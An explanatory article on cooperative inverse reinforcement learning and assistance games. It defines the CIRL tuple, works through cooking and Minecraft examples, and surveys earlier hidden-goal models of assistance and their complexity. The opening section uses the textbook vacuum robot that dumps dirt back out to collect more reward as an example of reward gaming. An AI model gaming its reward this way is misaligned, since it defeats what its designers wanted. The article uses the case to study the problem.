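# Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games: the formal definition

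## Background: sequential decisions, hidden information and shared payoffs

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a human and an AI assistant who receive the same payoff, where only the human knows what that payoff rewards. The assistant has to help while it is still learning what counts as help, and the human can make that learning easier or harder. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined the simplest assistance game, called CIRL. By convention, H stands for the human, R for the assistant (a robot in the 2016 paper), and θ for the reward parameter, which determines what the shared payoff rewards.

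The model is an attempt to state the value alignment problem precisely. A capable machine with the wrong objective can do harm by pursuing it well, and people tend to misstate their objectives. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues borrow an example from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook of a vacuum robot that earns reward every time it cleans up dirt. The robot maximizes its reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again.

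### Decisions over time

Showing that this behaviour really is "best" takes a model of someone who acts repeatedly in a world that responds. The standard one is the Markov decision process (MDP). Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, describe an MDP by four components:

- a set S of states of the world;
- a set A of actions;
- a transition function T, where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ after action a in state s;
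- a reward function R, where R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for action a in state s.

(R followed by arguments is the reward function, and R alone is the assistant.) "Markov" refers to the assumption, built into T and the reward function, that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history.

A decision-maker usually cares about more than the next reward. The common way to add up rewards over an unlimited future is to weight the reward at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The objective is then the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and the sum is finite if γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. This objective also equals the expected undiscounted total reward in a process that stops after each step with probability 1 − γ.

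A policy, written π, is a rule that picks an action given what the decision-maker has observed. In an MDP the current state is all it needs. The value of a policy from state s is the expected discounted sum of rewards that it collects from there, and it satisfies a recursive equation, with the sum running over all possible next states s′:

V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ T(s, π(s), s′) V(s′)

The value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. An optimal policy is one with the highest value.

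Suppose the vacuum robot's floor has two states, dirty and clean, and the robot can clean up, dump the dirt back or wait. Cleaning a dirty floor gives a reward of 1, everything else gives 0, and γ is 0.9. Starting from a dirty floor, the policy "clean up, then wait forever" has value 1. Alternating between cleaning up and dumping earns a reward on every second step, so that policy's value is 1 + 0.81 + 0.6561 + …, or about 5.26. The calculation correctly favors dumping, but only because the designer wrote down the wrong R. R is correct by definition in an MDP, and none of the four components can represent uncertainty about the reward.

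### Acting without seeing everything

The MDP also makes the strong assumption that the decision-maker always sees the current state. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) drops this assumption. It adds a set of possible observations and an observation function O, which gives the probability of each observation o after action a has led to state s′. The decision-maker sees o and has to infer the state.

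Acting on the latest observation alone works badly, since a robot in a building where many corridors look alike would do the same thing in all of them. What the decision-maker should carry forward is a belief, a probability distribution b over the possible states. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief into a new one:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

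The sum over the old states s gives the probability of each new state before accounting for the observation. Multiplying by O then gives more weight to the states that make the observation likely, and dividing by the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a tiger. An agent stands before two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. Opening the prize door pays 10 and opening the tiger's door costs 100. The agent can also listen, at a cost of 1, and it then hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. Say it begins with no idea, a belief of 0.5 for each side, and hears the tiger on the left. If the tiger is on the left, the probability of this was 0.85, and 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425. If the tiger is on the right, the agent misheard, and 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075. Dividing 0.425 by the total of 0.5 gives a new belief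 of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left. The transition function plays no part in the sum because the tiger stays where it is while the agent listens. (In the base case of an assistance game θ stays put in the same way.)

The table carries the example one step further.

| Heard so far | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Expected reward for opening the right-hand door now |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.50 | −45 |
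| left | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| left, left | 0.97 | +6.7 |

With one decision remaining, opening the right-hand door is better than listening once the belief exceeds 0.9. For an agent that plays indefinitely with discounting, the optimal policy is to keep listening until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If listening is accurate only 65% of the time, the required margin rises from two to five.

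In a POMDP, the belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that once the agent has computed it correctly, no further detail of the history would help it choose. The agent can therefore treat the belief as the state, which turns the POMDP into an MDP whose states are probability distributions. This simplifies the problem more in concept than in practice. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that MDPs can be solved in polynomial time, whereas POMDPs are PSPACE-complete, which places them among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

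A POMDP also has no separate category of information-gathering actions. Listening, like any other action, affects both the reward and the belief. An optimal policy listens exactly when the expected gain from better later decisions outweighs the reward lost by listening, so the reward function needs no separate bonus for gathering information.

### Games with a common payoff

Unlike the tiger, a second decision-maker may respond to what the agent believes, and then the best action for each depends on what the other does. Game theory studies these situations. The games most people think of first involve conflict. In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One takes both coins if the sides match, and the other takes them if they differ, so one player's gain is the other's loss.

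*Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009) defines a common-payoff game as one in which all players receive the same payoff as each other, whatever actions they take. Its example is two drivers who approach each other in a country without traffic rules. Both get 1 if they both choose left or both choose right, and 0 otherwise. Neither driver has any reason to mislead the other or to bargain. They may still crash, because the two safe outcomes have equal payoffs and so give them no basis for choosing a side.

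Many games fall in between. For example, a couple would rather see a film together than apart, but each prefers a different film. No outcome is best for both, because each player's first choice is the other's second. When players have a common payoff, they rank all outcomes identically, so the best outcome for the pair is well defined.

These are one-shot games. A Markov game extends them over time. It generalizes an MDP by letting several players choose actions at each step, with the next state and the rewards depending on everyone's choice. If the players' rewards are equal at every step, it is also a common-payoff game. A CIRL game is a common-payoff Markov game in which one player knows something the other does not.

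Assistance games model misalignment as a game without conflict, in which the human and the machine share a payoff. In economists' models of a principal, such as an employer, and an agent, such as an employee, misalignment comes from the employee's own desires. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that an artificial agent is different, because its designers could simply program in the correct reward function if they could write it down. On their view, the misalignment arises entirely from a gap in information. This is partly a stipulation, since the definition of the game gives the machine the human's reward as its objective and leaves open how anyone would build such a machine.

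### Inferring a reward from behaviour

If the assistant lacks information about the reward, an obvious place to look is the human's behaviour. Planning in an MDP starts from a reward function and produces behaviour; inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) runs the other way. The problem as Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed it is this: given measurements of an actor's behaviour over time, determine the reward function that the actor is optimizing. (Stuart Russell was later one of the four authors of the CIRL paper.)

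Inferring a reward from behaviour requires an assumption that links the two, and the original assumption is that the behaviour is optimal. Even then, the answer is rarely unique. A constant reward function makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour, and many less trivial reward functions usually fit as well. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and proposed heuristics for choosing among the candidates, such as preferring a reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin. More data of the same sort does not solve the problem, because even perfect knowledge of the optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. In 2021 Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed that, for a class of problems in which the actor's objective includes a bonus for randomness, the ambiguity can be removed by observing demonstrations of the same reward under two different discount factors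 or in sufficiently different environments.

Another response to the ambiguity is to keep a belief over reward functions. In the Bayesian version of IRL that Hadfield-Menell uses, θ is a hidden part of the state, and the human's choices are observations that give evidence about it, like the tiger's noises above. The observer begins with a prior over θ and multiplies the probability of each θ by the probability that a person with that θ would have acted as H did. This requires a model of how people act. A common choice makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the expected discounted reward from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. The person acts at random when β = 0 and gets closer to always choosing the best action as β grows.

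Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two flaws in the plan to solve value alignment with IRL alone, in which a robot watches the human, infers her reward function and acts on it as its own. They illustrated both flaws with examples involving coffee.

The first problem is that the robot would adopt the person's reward function as its own. If her behaviour, especially in the morning, shows that she wants coffee, the robot would then want coffee for itself, but she wants the robot to bring her some. This is easy to fix. The robot's objective should always be to maximize reward for the human, and learning about her reward function then makes the robot better at this without changing the objective.

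The second, deeper flaw is that IRL assumes the observed behaviour is an efficient way of getting the task done. Making coffee efficiently while a robot watches is a poor way to teach the robot to make it. A person who wanted the robot to learn would explain the steps, show it where the spare coffee is and warn it about leaving the pot on the hot plate. The robot might ask about the button with the steam symbol, or practise under supervision. Standard IRL cannot represent any of this, because it assumes that the human acts as if nobody were learning from her and that the robot only watches. Allowing for human error does not help much, because the exp(βQ) model describes a person who sometimes misses the best action for the task, not one who deliberately chooses another action because it is more informative.

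An ordinary POMDP that treats the human's choices as observations also cannot easily model such a person. Hadfield-Menell gives the example of someone using a coffee machine for the first time, who can either name today's drink or spend five minutes describing her tastes in general. The longer description is worthwhile only if the machine will use the information later and doesn't already have it. Her choice therefore depends on the machine's belief as well as the state of the world, whereas a POMDP's observation function depends only on the state and the action.

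The model has to include the person being helped as a decision-maker who takes the assistant's ignorance into account. The remaining problem is to formally define the task they share, which is to help this person when only she knows what counts as help.

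## Writing down the game: players, actions, information and reward

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write a CIRL game as a tuple, which is an ordered list of parts:

M = (S, {A^H, A^R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ)

Compared with an MDP, the game adds a set of actions for each player, a set Θ of possible values for the reward parameter, and a probability distribution P₀ over starting points. In an example from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018), a human and a robot prepare a meal together. The human wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, but she cannot directly tell the robot which.

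| Part | Meaning | In the cooking game |
|---|---|---|
| S | World states, which both players see | Units of meat, bread and tomatoes prepared so far, in that order |
| A^H, A^R | Actions of the human and of the assistant | The same four for each: prepare one unit of meat, bread or tomatoes, or wait |
| T | T(s, a^H, a^R, s′), the probability that s′ comes next | Adds the new units to the counts, with certainty |
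| Θ | Possible values of θ | Sandwich = (1, 2, 0) and soup = (1, 1, 2) |
| R | R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), the shared reward | 1 if the counts match the recipe she wants, otherwise 0 |
| P₀ | P₀(s₀, θ), the joint probability of a starting state and a θ | An empty counter, with probability 1/2 for each recipe |
| γ | Discount factor | Probably 0.95 (see below) |

The game starts with a random draw of s₀ and θ from P₀. H sees θ and R does not. Each step t then goes as follows:

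1. Both players see the state s_t.
2. They choose their actions at the same time.
3. Both receive the reward R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; θ), and each sees what the other did.
4. The next state follows from T.

θ stays the same throughout, and the semicolon in the reward function is there to set it apart from the things that change. It doesn't have to be a number. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, suggest that for a programming task θ could be a set of tests that the finished code should pass. In their own game, where an assistant helps someone build a house in Minecraft, θ is the complete plan of the house.

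What remains is to state what each player can base a choice on. The policies have these types:

π^H : (S × A^H × A^R)* × S × Θ → A^H

π^R : (S × A^H × A^R)* × S → A^R

The star means "any number of repetitions", so both policies take the list of past states and actions followed by the current state. The human's policy also takes θ. That one extra input is the whole difference in information between the players. A policy pair has the value

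J(π^H, π^R) = E[Σ γ^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; θ)]

where the expectation covers the draw from P₀ as well as any chance in the transitions.

Published versions of these types contain slips that are easy to copy. The 2016 paper gives the history as [A^H × A^R × S]*, which leaves out the first state, as one of its reviewers noticed. In his dissertation, Hadfield-Menell writes (S × A^H × A^R)*, which leaves out the current state, although his later definitions pass it to the policy separately. Laidlaw and colleagues define the assistant's history correctly, but they let the human's policy depend only on s and θ, and they cite the 2016 paper for the claim that some optimal human policy has this form. The 2016 paper shows the weaker result that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and R's belief, with θ as a further input for the human. The belief can't be dropped in general.

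To see why, suppose there are four possible goals, the human has two buttons that change nothing in the world, and the assistant can attempt a goal only once, at a time it chooses. Two presses are enough to identify any of the four goals, but for some goals the second press must differ from the first. Since the state and θ are the same at both presses, the human must take into account what she has already conveyed.

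### How the cooking game goes

In a study with human participants, Malik and colleagues gave each pair two rounds, which allows at most four units of food, the number the soup needs. The highest value they report for the cooking game is 0.9025, or 0.95², which is consistent with a discount factor of 0.95 and a reward that always arrives after two rounds.

They also computed an optimal policy pair. R first prepares meat, which both recipes need. H then prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and waits if she wants a sandwich. She could prepare some of the bread instead of waiting, but soup needs bread too, so R might misread her. R knows that she would have prepared tomatoes for soup, so it infers from her waiting that she wants a sandwich. In the second round, H and R prepare whatever is missing.

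With only these two recipes, R does not need the signal. Suppose R makes meat and then bread, whatever H does. For a sandwich, H adds one unit of bread and waits once, and for soup she makes tomatoes twice. The right meal is ready after two rounds either way, so this pair of policies is also optimal. It would no longer be optimal if there were a third recipe of one meat and three tomatoes. That dish takes all four actions, so R would have to make at least one unit of tomatoes, which would spoil a sandwich. R's choices would then have to depend on what H does.

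### Simultaneous moves or turns

In the 2016 definition, both players move at once. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) uses the same tuple, but the human moves first at each step and the robot sees her action before choosing its own. In the human study with the cooking game, the robot moved first.

The order of moves can matter a lot. Suppose a game has one step and two equally likely goals, R has to push an object left or right, and H can press one of two buttons that do nothing. If they move simultaneously, R has to act before seeing which button H pressed, so it is right half the time. If H moves first, they can agree beforehand which button stands for which goal, and R is always right. The difference shrinks over a long game, since simultaneous moves only delay the information by a step.

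Simultaneous moves suit a shared workspace in which neither party waits for the other, such as the Minecraft building site. Having the human move first suits requests and answers. Having the robot move first lets the human respond to its choice. In the soup example, one unit of bread and one of tomatoes are missing after the first round. If both players act at once, they may make the same ingredient unless they have already agreed who makes which. If H sees R's choice first, she can make the other one.

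The same definition can describe a game in which the players take turns. The state can record whose turn it is, and T and R can ignore the other player's action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do this in an example about making office supplies, where the robot's action has no effect in the first round and the human's has none in the second. If a round with two moves is split into two steps, the discount factor per step should be √γ, so that a whole round is still discounted by γ.

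### Reward for states or for actions

The general form R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) lets the reward depend on the state, both players' actions and θ. Malik and colleagues use the special case in which it depends only on the state and θ. This suits tasks whose goal is a finished product. But if the cooking game continued after the meal was ready, the pair would collect the reward again at every step. The modeller therefore has to end the game at that point or move it to a state that gives no reward.

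Because the reward function takes actions as inputs, it can penalize effort. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained two simulated agents to collect objects on a grid. Only the "principal", which stood in for the human, knew which kind of object counted. With no penalty for moving, the assistant contributed 1.3 of a joint reward of 4.6. With a penalty of 0.4 for each move by the principal, the assistant contributed 3.2 of 3.6, so the penalty largely determined how the agents divided the work.

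Laidlaw and colleagues reward each reduction in d(s, θ), the number of changes still needed to make the building match the plan. A correct block earns +1 and an incorrect one −1. (Their printed formula, d(s′, θ) − d(s, θ), has the sign reversed; the +1 for a correct block requires d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ).) If γ is 1, these rewards add up to the total reduction in d(s, θ), so they favor the same final building as a single reward at the end would. Rewarding each step mainly helps an algorithm that learns by trial and error.

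### The prior and the horizon

P₀ is a joint distribution over the starting state and θ, so the starting state can be evidence about what the human wants. Suppose that in the cooking game there is a tomato on the counter on half the days when she wants soup, and never when she wants a sandwich. If R sees a tomato, it knows she wants soup. If the counter is empty, the probability that she wants a sandwich rises from 1/2 to 2/3 before anyone acts. This is why Lazarski and Fisac define R's initial belief as the distribution of θ given s₀.

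Others use simpler priors. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation uses separate distributions for the starting state and θ, and *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses a fixed starting state and a distribution over θ. Either works if the game begins before the human has affected the environment. If she has lived in the house for years, the state of her kitchen is evidence of her tastes, and treating the two as independent discards that evidence.

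The 2016 definition allows γ to be anything from 0 to 1 and sets no horizon (a fixed number of steps). If γ is 1 and the game never ends, the total reward can be infinite, and the highest expected reward may be undefined. Hadfield-Menell later required γ to be below 1. Laidlaw and colleagues instead end the game after T steps (their T is a number, not the transition function), so they can allow γ = 1.

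A discount suits an assistant with no natural end date, and a horizon suits a task such as cooking one meal. With a horizon, the best action usually depends on how much time is left. A policy that takes the full history has this information, but one that takes only the state and the belief has it only if the state includes a clock, as in the office-supplies example.

### The assistant does not see the reward

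R does not observe the reward, though readers who know reinforcement learning may assume it does because the 2016 paper states that both actors "receive reward" at each step. The reward is not among the inputs of π^R, and "receive" only means that the same sum measures how well both players have done. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues confirm this reading later in the paper, when they note that a robot acting alone after a training phase gets no further observations of its reward. That would be false if the reward arrived as a signal at every step.

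If R saw the reward, much of the problem would disappear. In the Minecraft game, the assistant could work out the plan without the human's help by repeatedly placing a block while she stood still and checking whether the reward was +1 or −1. In general, R knows the function R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), so a single observed reward rules out every θ that would have produced a different number. This issue doesn't show up in the cooking game because its only reward comes at the end, too late for R to use.

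Training the assistant can still involve the reward. Laidlaw and colleagues train theirs in simulation, where the program has access to the plan and can use the rewards to improve the policy, but the policy itself takes only the history as input. Woodward and colleagues withheld rewards until the end of each task so that the assistant had to learn the goal from the other player.

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a game in which the assistant does see the reward. The human's preference can change every round, and the players have no prior over it. The assistant learns from the reward how well its action did that round, but not how well another action would have done, and the preference may have changed by the next round. An assistance game with visible rewards needs something else to keep θ hidden, as the changing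 preference does here.

### What both players know

θ is the only part of the definition that R doesn't know. Both players know P₀, the transition function, the reward function and the action sets. Each also knows that the other knows them, and so on, which game theorists call common knowledge. The waiting signal in the cooking game relies on this. H waits because she expects R to read it as "sandwich", and R reads it that way because it expects her to have thought this through.

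Lazarski and Fisac point out that either player can compute R's belief, given a particular human policy, because both know P₀ and see the same history. The same action changes the belief differently under different policies. For example, waiting means "sandwich" only if H would have made tomatoes had she wanted soup. The policies are not part of the tuple, so H can know M completely and still not know how R will interpret her. How the two players come to expect the same policies is a separate problem, which the 2016 paper leaves to future work.

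One reviewer of the 2016 paper found it "strange" that H should know a probability distribution over her own θ rather than simply choose θ. The reviewer suggested treating P₀ as the robot's prior belief. That interpretation works, but H still has to know what the belief is. If R is already nearly sure that she wants a sandwich, she can just start on the bread, but if R leans towards soup, she may need to signal what she wants. The value J also averages over P₀, so a jointly optimal pair of policies is the best plan the two could make together before H learns θ. That plan may do badly for a rare θ in order to do better for common ones.

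The definition doesn't require P₀ to be accurate about real people. If P₀ assigns a θ probability zero, that probability stays zero whatever the human does, because Bayes' rule updates a prior probability by multiplying it. Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, accordingly claims that the human is never worse off with such an assistant than without one only under certain assumptions about which reward functions the prior covers and how it is biased.

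### Teaching and learning are means

The reward function R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) has no term that rewards H for teaching or R for learning θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with research on optimal teaching, where efficient learning is the objective. In a CIRL game, teaching and learning are worthwhile only for the reward they lead to, as listening for the tiger is. In the cooking game, one optimal policy pair has H signal and R respond, and another, which earns the same reward, has R make meat and then bread without using anything it has learned.

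Adding a bonus for a more certain belief to the reward would therefore change the problem. With a large enough bonus, R might keep asking questions after the answers had stopped affecting what it should do, and H might spoil a dish just to give R information about θ. The bonus also doesn't fit the definition unless the state includes the belief, because the reward function takes only the state, the actions and θ. It can still be a useful shortcut for an algorithm that can't compute the optimal pair, but it doesn't belong in the statement of the game.

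### First reactions and a change of name

The four NIPS 2016 reviewers of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues were interested but far from convinced. Two of them called the model novel. The reviewer who objected to the prior liked that one framework covered both IRL and optimal teaching, but found the theoretical results straightforward and some proofs "hand wavy". Another thought the work's value depended on how realistic the model was, and complained that the first worked example came only on page 6. One asked for experiments with real data, and one doubted both the novelty and the technical quality. All four rated their confidence at 2, meaning they had understood the paper "reasonably well".

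The name "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning" presents the game as a variation on IRL. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) explains that R faces an IRL problem because it has to infer θ from what H does, and that the problem is cooperative because H has a reason to act informatively. The name fits less well when the focus is on helping rather than inferring the reward. By 2020 the term "assistance game" was in use, for instance in *AvE* (2020), for the problem of maximizing a common reward whose parameters only the human knows.

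Authors disagree about how much the newer name, "assistance games", covers. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) write that assistance games are "also known as" CIRL games, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use nearly the same words. Russell, as well as Lazarski and Fisac, describe CIRL as the original name for assistance games.

Hadfield-Menell, by contrast, said in a 2021 interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan that CIRL is a subclass of assistance games, intended as the simplest base case. Laidlaw and colleagues also use "assistance game" for a family of models, which includes the earlier hidden-goal MDP (2014). Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) extend the term to games in which the players see only part of the world, in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*.

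Russell has co-authored papers with both usages, and Hadfield-Menell co-authored the paper by Fickinger and colleagues, which treats the names as synonyms. The wider sense of "assistance game" is more practical because it leaves "CIRL" free for the exact definition above. A theorem about "assistance games" may have been proved only for the base case, so it is worth checking which definition the paper uses.

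### Is it a CIRL game?

A stated problem is a CIRL game if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

1. Are there exactly two players, with the same reward at every step?
2. Do both see the full world state and each other's actions?
3. Is θ drawn once, seen by the human at the start, and constant from then on?
4. Is θ the only thing the assistant doesn't know, and is the reward absent from its observations?
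5. Do both know the prior and the rules?
6. Is the human's policy something to be chosen, and not a fixed part of the environment?

Turn order, the form of the reward function and the choice between a horizon and a discount don't affect the answer.

| Problem | CIRL game? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking game (Malik and colleagues) | Yes | The turns can go into the state |
| House building (Laidlaw and colleagues) | Yes, as they define the game | It becomes a problem for one decision-maker when they fix the human's policy to train the assistant |
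| Collecting objects (Woodward and colleagues) | No | The players don't observe each other's actions, and in some experiments they see only part of the grid |
| Online assistance game (Ananthakrishnan and colleagues) | No | θ can change every round, and the assistant sees the reward |
| Multi-principal game (Fickinger and colleagues) | No | There are several humans, whose payoffs may differ |

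## Treating the human as part of the environment: models of assistance before 2016

A solution to a CIRL game specifies one policy for the human and one for the assistant. Earlier models of assistance take the human's policy as given, like the rules of the physical world. In these models, the assistant is the only decision-maker, and the human is a part of its environment that knows the goal.

### The hidden-goal MDP

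Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, give the fullest account of such a model, the hidden-goal MDP. Fern and colleagues had introduced it in 2007 as an "assistant POMDP", in a conference paper with the same title. It is a tuple

(S, G, A, A′, T, R, π, I_S, I_G)

in which R is the reward function. All but one of the parts have a counterpart in a CIRL game.

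| Part | Meaning | Counterpart in a CIRL game |
|---|---|---|
| S | World states, which both parties see | S |
| G | A finite set of possible goals | Θ |
| A, A′ | Actions of the human and of the assistant | A^H, A^R |
| T | T(s, g, a, s′), the probability that s′ follows when either party takes action a and the goal is g | T, which does not depend on θ |
| R | R(s, g, a), the reward for one action by either party | R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) |
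| π | The human's policy: the probability of each of her actions, given the state and the goal | None, because a solution has to supply it |
| I_S, I_G | Distributions of the starting state and of the goal | P₀, which also lets the two depend on each other |

An episode begins with a randomly drawn state and goal. The human (whom Fern and colleagues call "the agent") and the assistant then alternate, one action each, until they reach the goal or run out of time. Either can pass. The assistant sees the state and the human's actions but not the goal, and it tries to maximize the expected sum of rewards for both parties' actions.

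The human's policy π "need not be optimal in any sense". She may take detours or always open the left-hand cupboard first, and the modeller only has to supply the probabilities of her actions. The human has no memory in this model, since π depends only on the current state and the goal. She can still react to the assistant's past actions if their effects show in the state, for instance by walking through a door it has opened. The assistant's policy must depend on the whole history, because any of the human's past actions may be evidence about the goal.

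If the assistant knew the human's goal, it would face an ordinary MDP in which each transition combines its own action with the human's response. Instead, there is one MDP for each possible goal, all with the same states, and the assistant doesn't know which one it is in. The problem is therefore a POMDP in which the goal is the only hidden part of the state.

### Why the best help is hard to compute

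In *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, Fern and Tadepalli (2010) proved that this kind of POMDP is as hard as the general case, even though only one thing is hidden and it never changes. Deciding whether some assistant policy reaches a given expected reward within a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, even if T is deterministic. For general POMDPs with deterministic transitions, the same question is NP-complete, which computer scientists believe is easier.

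The proof shows how to turn any quantified Boolean formula into a hidden-goal MDP. Deciding whether such a formula is true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. A small example is

∀x₁ ∃x₂ (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂)

which states that for either truth value of x₁ there is a value of x₂ that makes both bracketed clauses true. The formula is true, because x₂ can always be the opposite of x₁.

In the corresponding hidden-goal MDP, each clause is a possible goal, and the human's goal is chosen at random from them. She sets x₁ by tossing a coin, then the assistant sets x₂, and in longer formulas they keep alternating. The reward is 1 if the goal clause is true at the end and 0 otherwise. An assistant that sets x₂ to the opposite of x₁ always gets the reward.

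Replacing the second clause with (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) makes the formula false. If the coin makes x₁ true, both clauses are true. If it makes x₁ false, each value of x₂ satisfies only one clause, and the assistant has to guess which one is the goal. Its best expected reward is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. In general, the assistant can achieve an expected reward of 1 exactly when the formula is true, so any method that solves every hidden-goal MDP can also decide every quantified formula. The state shows whether the goal clause is already true, but by then the assistant has nothing left to do.

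The transitions are deterministic, so the randomness comes from the human's coin tosses. The assistant can learn nothing useful about her goal from these tosses, and Fern and colleagues call such cases "quite pathological" compared with realistic ones. A person's actions usually give some evidence of her goal, as when someone heading for the kitchen walks towards it.

### Helper actions and the entropy bound

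Fern and Tadepalli therefore defined a narrower model, the helper-action MDP, with three restrictions:

- The human is competent, so she would do reasonably well without help.
- She recognizes and accepts any help that suits her goal.
- Unhelpful offers do her no harm.

For each human action a there is a helper action h. If a is opening a door, for example, h is opening it for the human. In each state, the human's goal determines which of her actions are acceptable. If the assistant offers h and a is acceptable, she takes a and the pair receive a reward of 1. If a is not acceptable, she takes an action that is, and they receive nothing. An assistant that knew the goal would receive 1 every time, so the regret, the shortfall compared with that assistant, is the number of rejected offers.

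Computing the best policy is still PSPACE-complete if the environment is random, but a simple myopic rule does well. The assistant keeps a list of the goals consistent with everything the human has done and offers the action that is acceptable for the largest share of them, weighted by prior probability. Fern and Tadepalli proved that this rule's expected regret is at most the entropy of the goal distribution, Σ p(g) log₂(1/p(g)).

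The proof uses the fact that each rejection at least halves the total prior probability of the goals on the list. If the offer suited goals with at least half of this probability, the rejection eliminates those goals. If the offer suited goals with less than half, the action the human took instead suits goals with no more probability than that, because otherwise the assistant would have offered it. Only the goals that suit her action remain, so less than half of the probability is left. After n rejections, the remaining goals have a total probability of at most 2^−n. The true goal g is always among them, so n can't exceed log₂(1/p(g)). Averaging this limit over the prior gives the entropy.

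Suppose a person is walking to one of four rooms. At the first fork, the left door leads towards the kitchen and office, and the right door towards the bathroom and storeroom. A second fork separates the rooms in each pair. The assistant opens one door at each fork.

| Room | Prior probability | Wrong doors under the myopic rule | Upper bound, log₂(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
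| Office | 1/4 | 1 | 2 |
| Bathroom | 1/8 | 1 | 3 |
| Storeroom | 1/8 | 2 | 3 |
| Average | | 0.625 | 1.75 |

With eight equally likely rooms behind three forks, each door has an even chance of being wrong, so any assistant opens 1.5 wrong doors on average, half the bound of 3. No rule could therefore do better on average than the myopic rule here. Fern and Tadepalli proved that the myopic rule is optimal whenever each goal leaves the human only one acceptable action in each state. They left open whether the gap between the average and the bound can be closed in general.

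The bound grows slowly with the number of goals, and the assistant doesn't need the right prior. If it treats all goals as equally likely, it makes at most log₂|G| wrong offers in any episode, which is nine for 1,000 goals. But the result depends heavily on the second restriction, because someone who ignores good offers gives the assistant no reward and misleading evidence.

### Fitting the human model and testing the assistant

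An assistant can't use a hidden-goal MDP until someone supplies π. Fern and colleagues assume that people are close to optimal at simple, tedious tasks. They remove the assistant from the model, compute the value Q of each human action for each goal, and use the exp(βQ) model as a first guess at π. The assistant treats these probabilities as if they came from a certain number of earlier observations, then adds the real ones. Suppose two routes are equally short and the initial guess counts as ten observations, five for each route. If the user then takes the left route ten times in a row, the estimated probability of "left" rises from 0.5 to 15/20, or 0.75.

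During a task, the assistant updates its belief about the goal by Bayes' rule after each human action. It then scores each of its own actions a by

Σ P(g | history) Q_g(s, a)

where the sum runs over the goals and Q_g is the value of the action if the goal were g and the assistant knew it. The score is a weighted average that ignores the value of gathering information, because it assumes that all doubt about the goal will vanish after the next step.

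Twelve computer science graduate students at Oregon State University tested this assistant in two games. In the first, they fetched things such as wood or gold from a 7-by-7 grid with closed doors between the squares. After each action, the assistant could open a door. Fern and colleagues compared the number of actions players took with the smallest number an unassisted player would have needed. Two versions of the assistant saved 51% and 55% of the actions. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%.

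The second game was a kitchen with eight recipes. The assistant could take several actions in a row and do almost anything the player could, except pour ingredients, which was irreversible. Two versions saved 54% and 64%. The player could not simply ignore what the assistant had done, so this game is not a helper-action MDP and the entropy bound doesn't explain the result.

These savings are large, but they were measured against a calculated optimum, not against people playing without help. Fern and colleagues consider this a pessimistic measure, because unassisted players would probably have wasted some moves. However, the players were computer science students, and the assistant had the tasks' short list of goals in advance.

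In the third test, a program suggested folders for opening and saving files. Fern and colleagues replayed 810 logged requests in a hierarchy of 226 folders, with a simulated user that accepted any suggestion that shortened the path and otherwise navigated optimally. When the program offered three suggestions and revised them after every click, the simulated user reached the right folder in 1.23 clicks on average. The average was 1.37 clicks with an existing predictor that made its suggestions only once, from a restricted set of folders, and 2.6 with the Windows default. The test shows that the method can predict destinations from real logs, but the simulated user satisfied the second restriction by construction.

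### When the assistant has to ask

A myopic assistant works in these games because the human reveals her goal by pursuing it. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, studied a system that learns about its user only by asking questions. The hidden state is the user's utility function, which gives each outcome a value from 0 to 1 and never changes. The system can ask a question, which incurs a penalty, or end the process by deciding on her behalf. Her answers are noisy, and a fixed response model gives the probability of each answer for each utility function.

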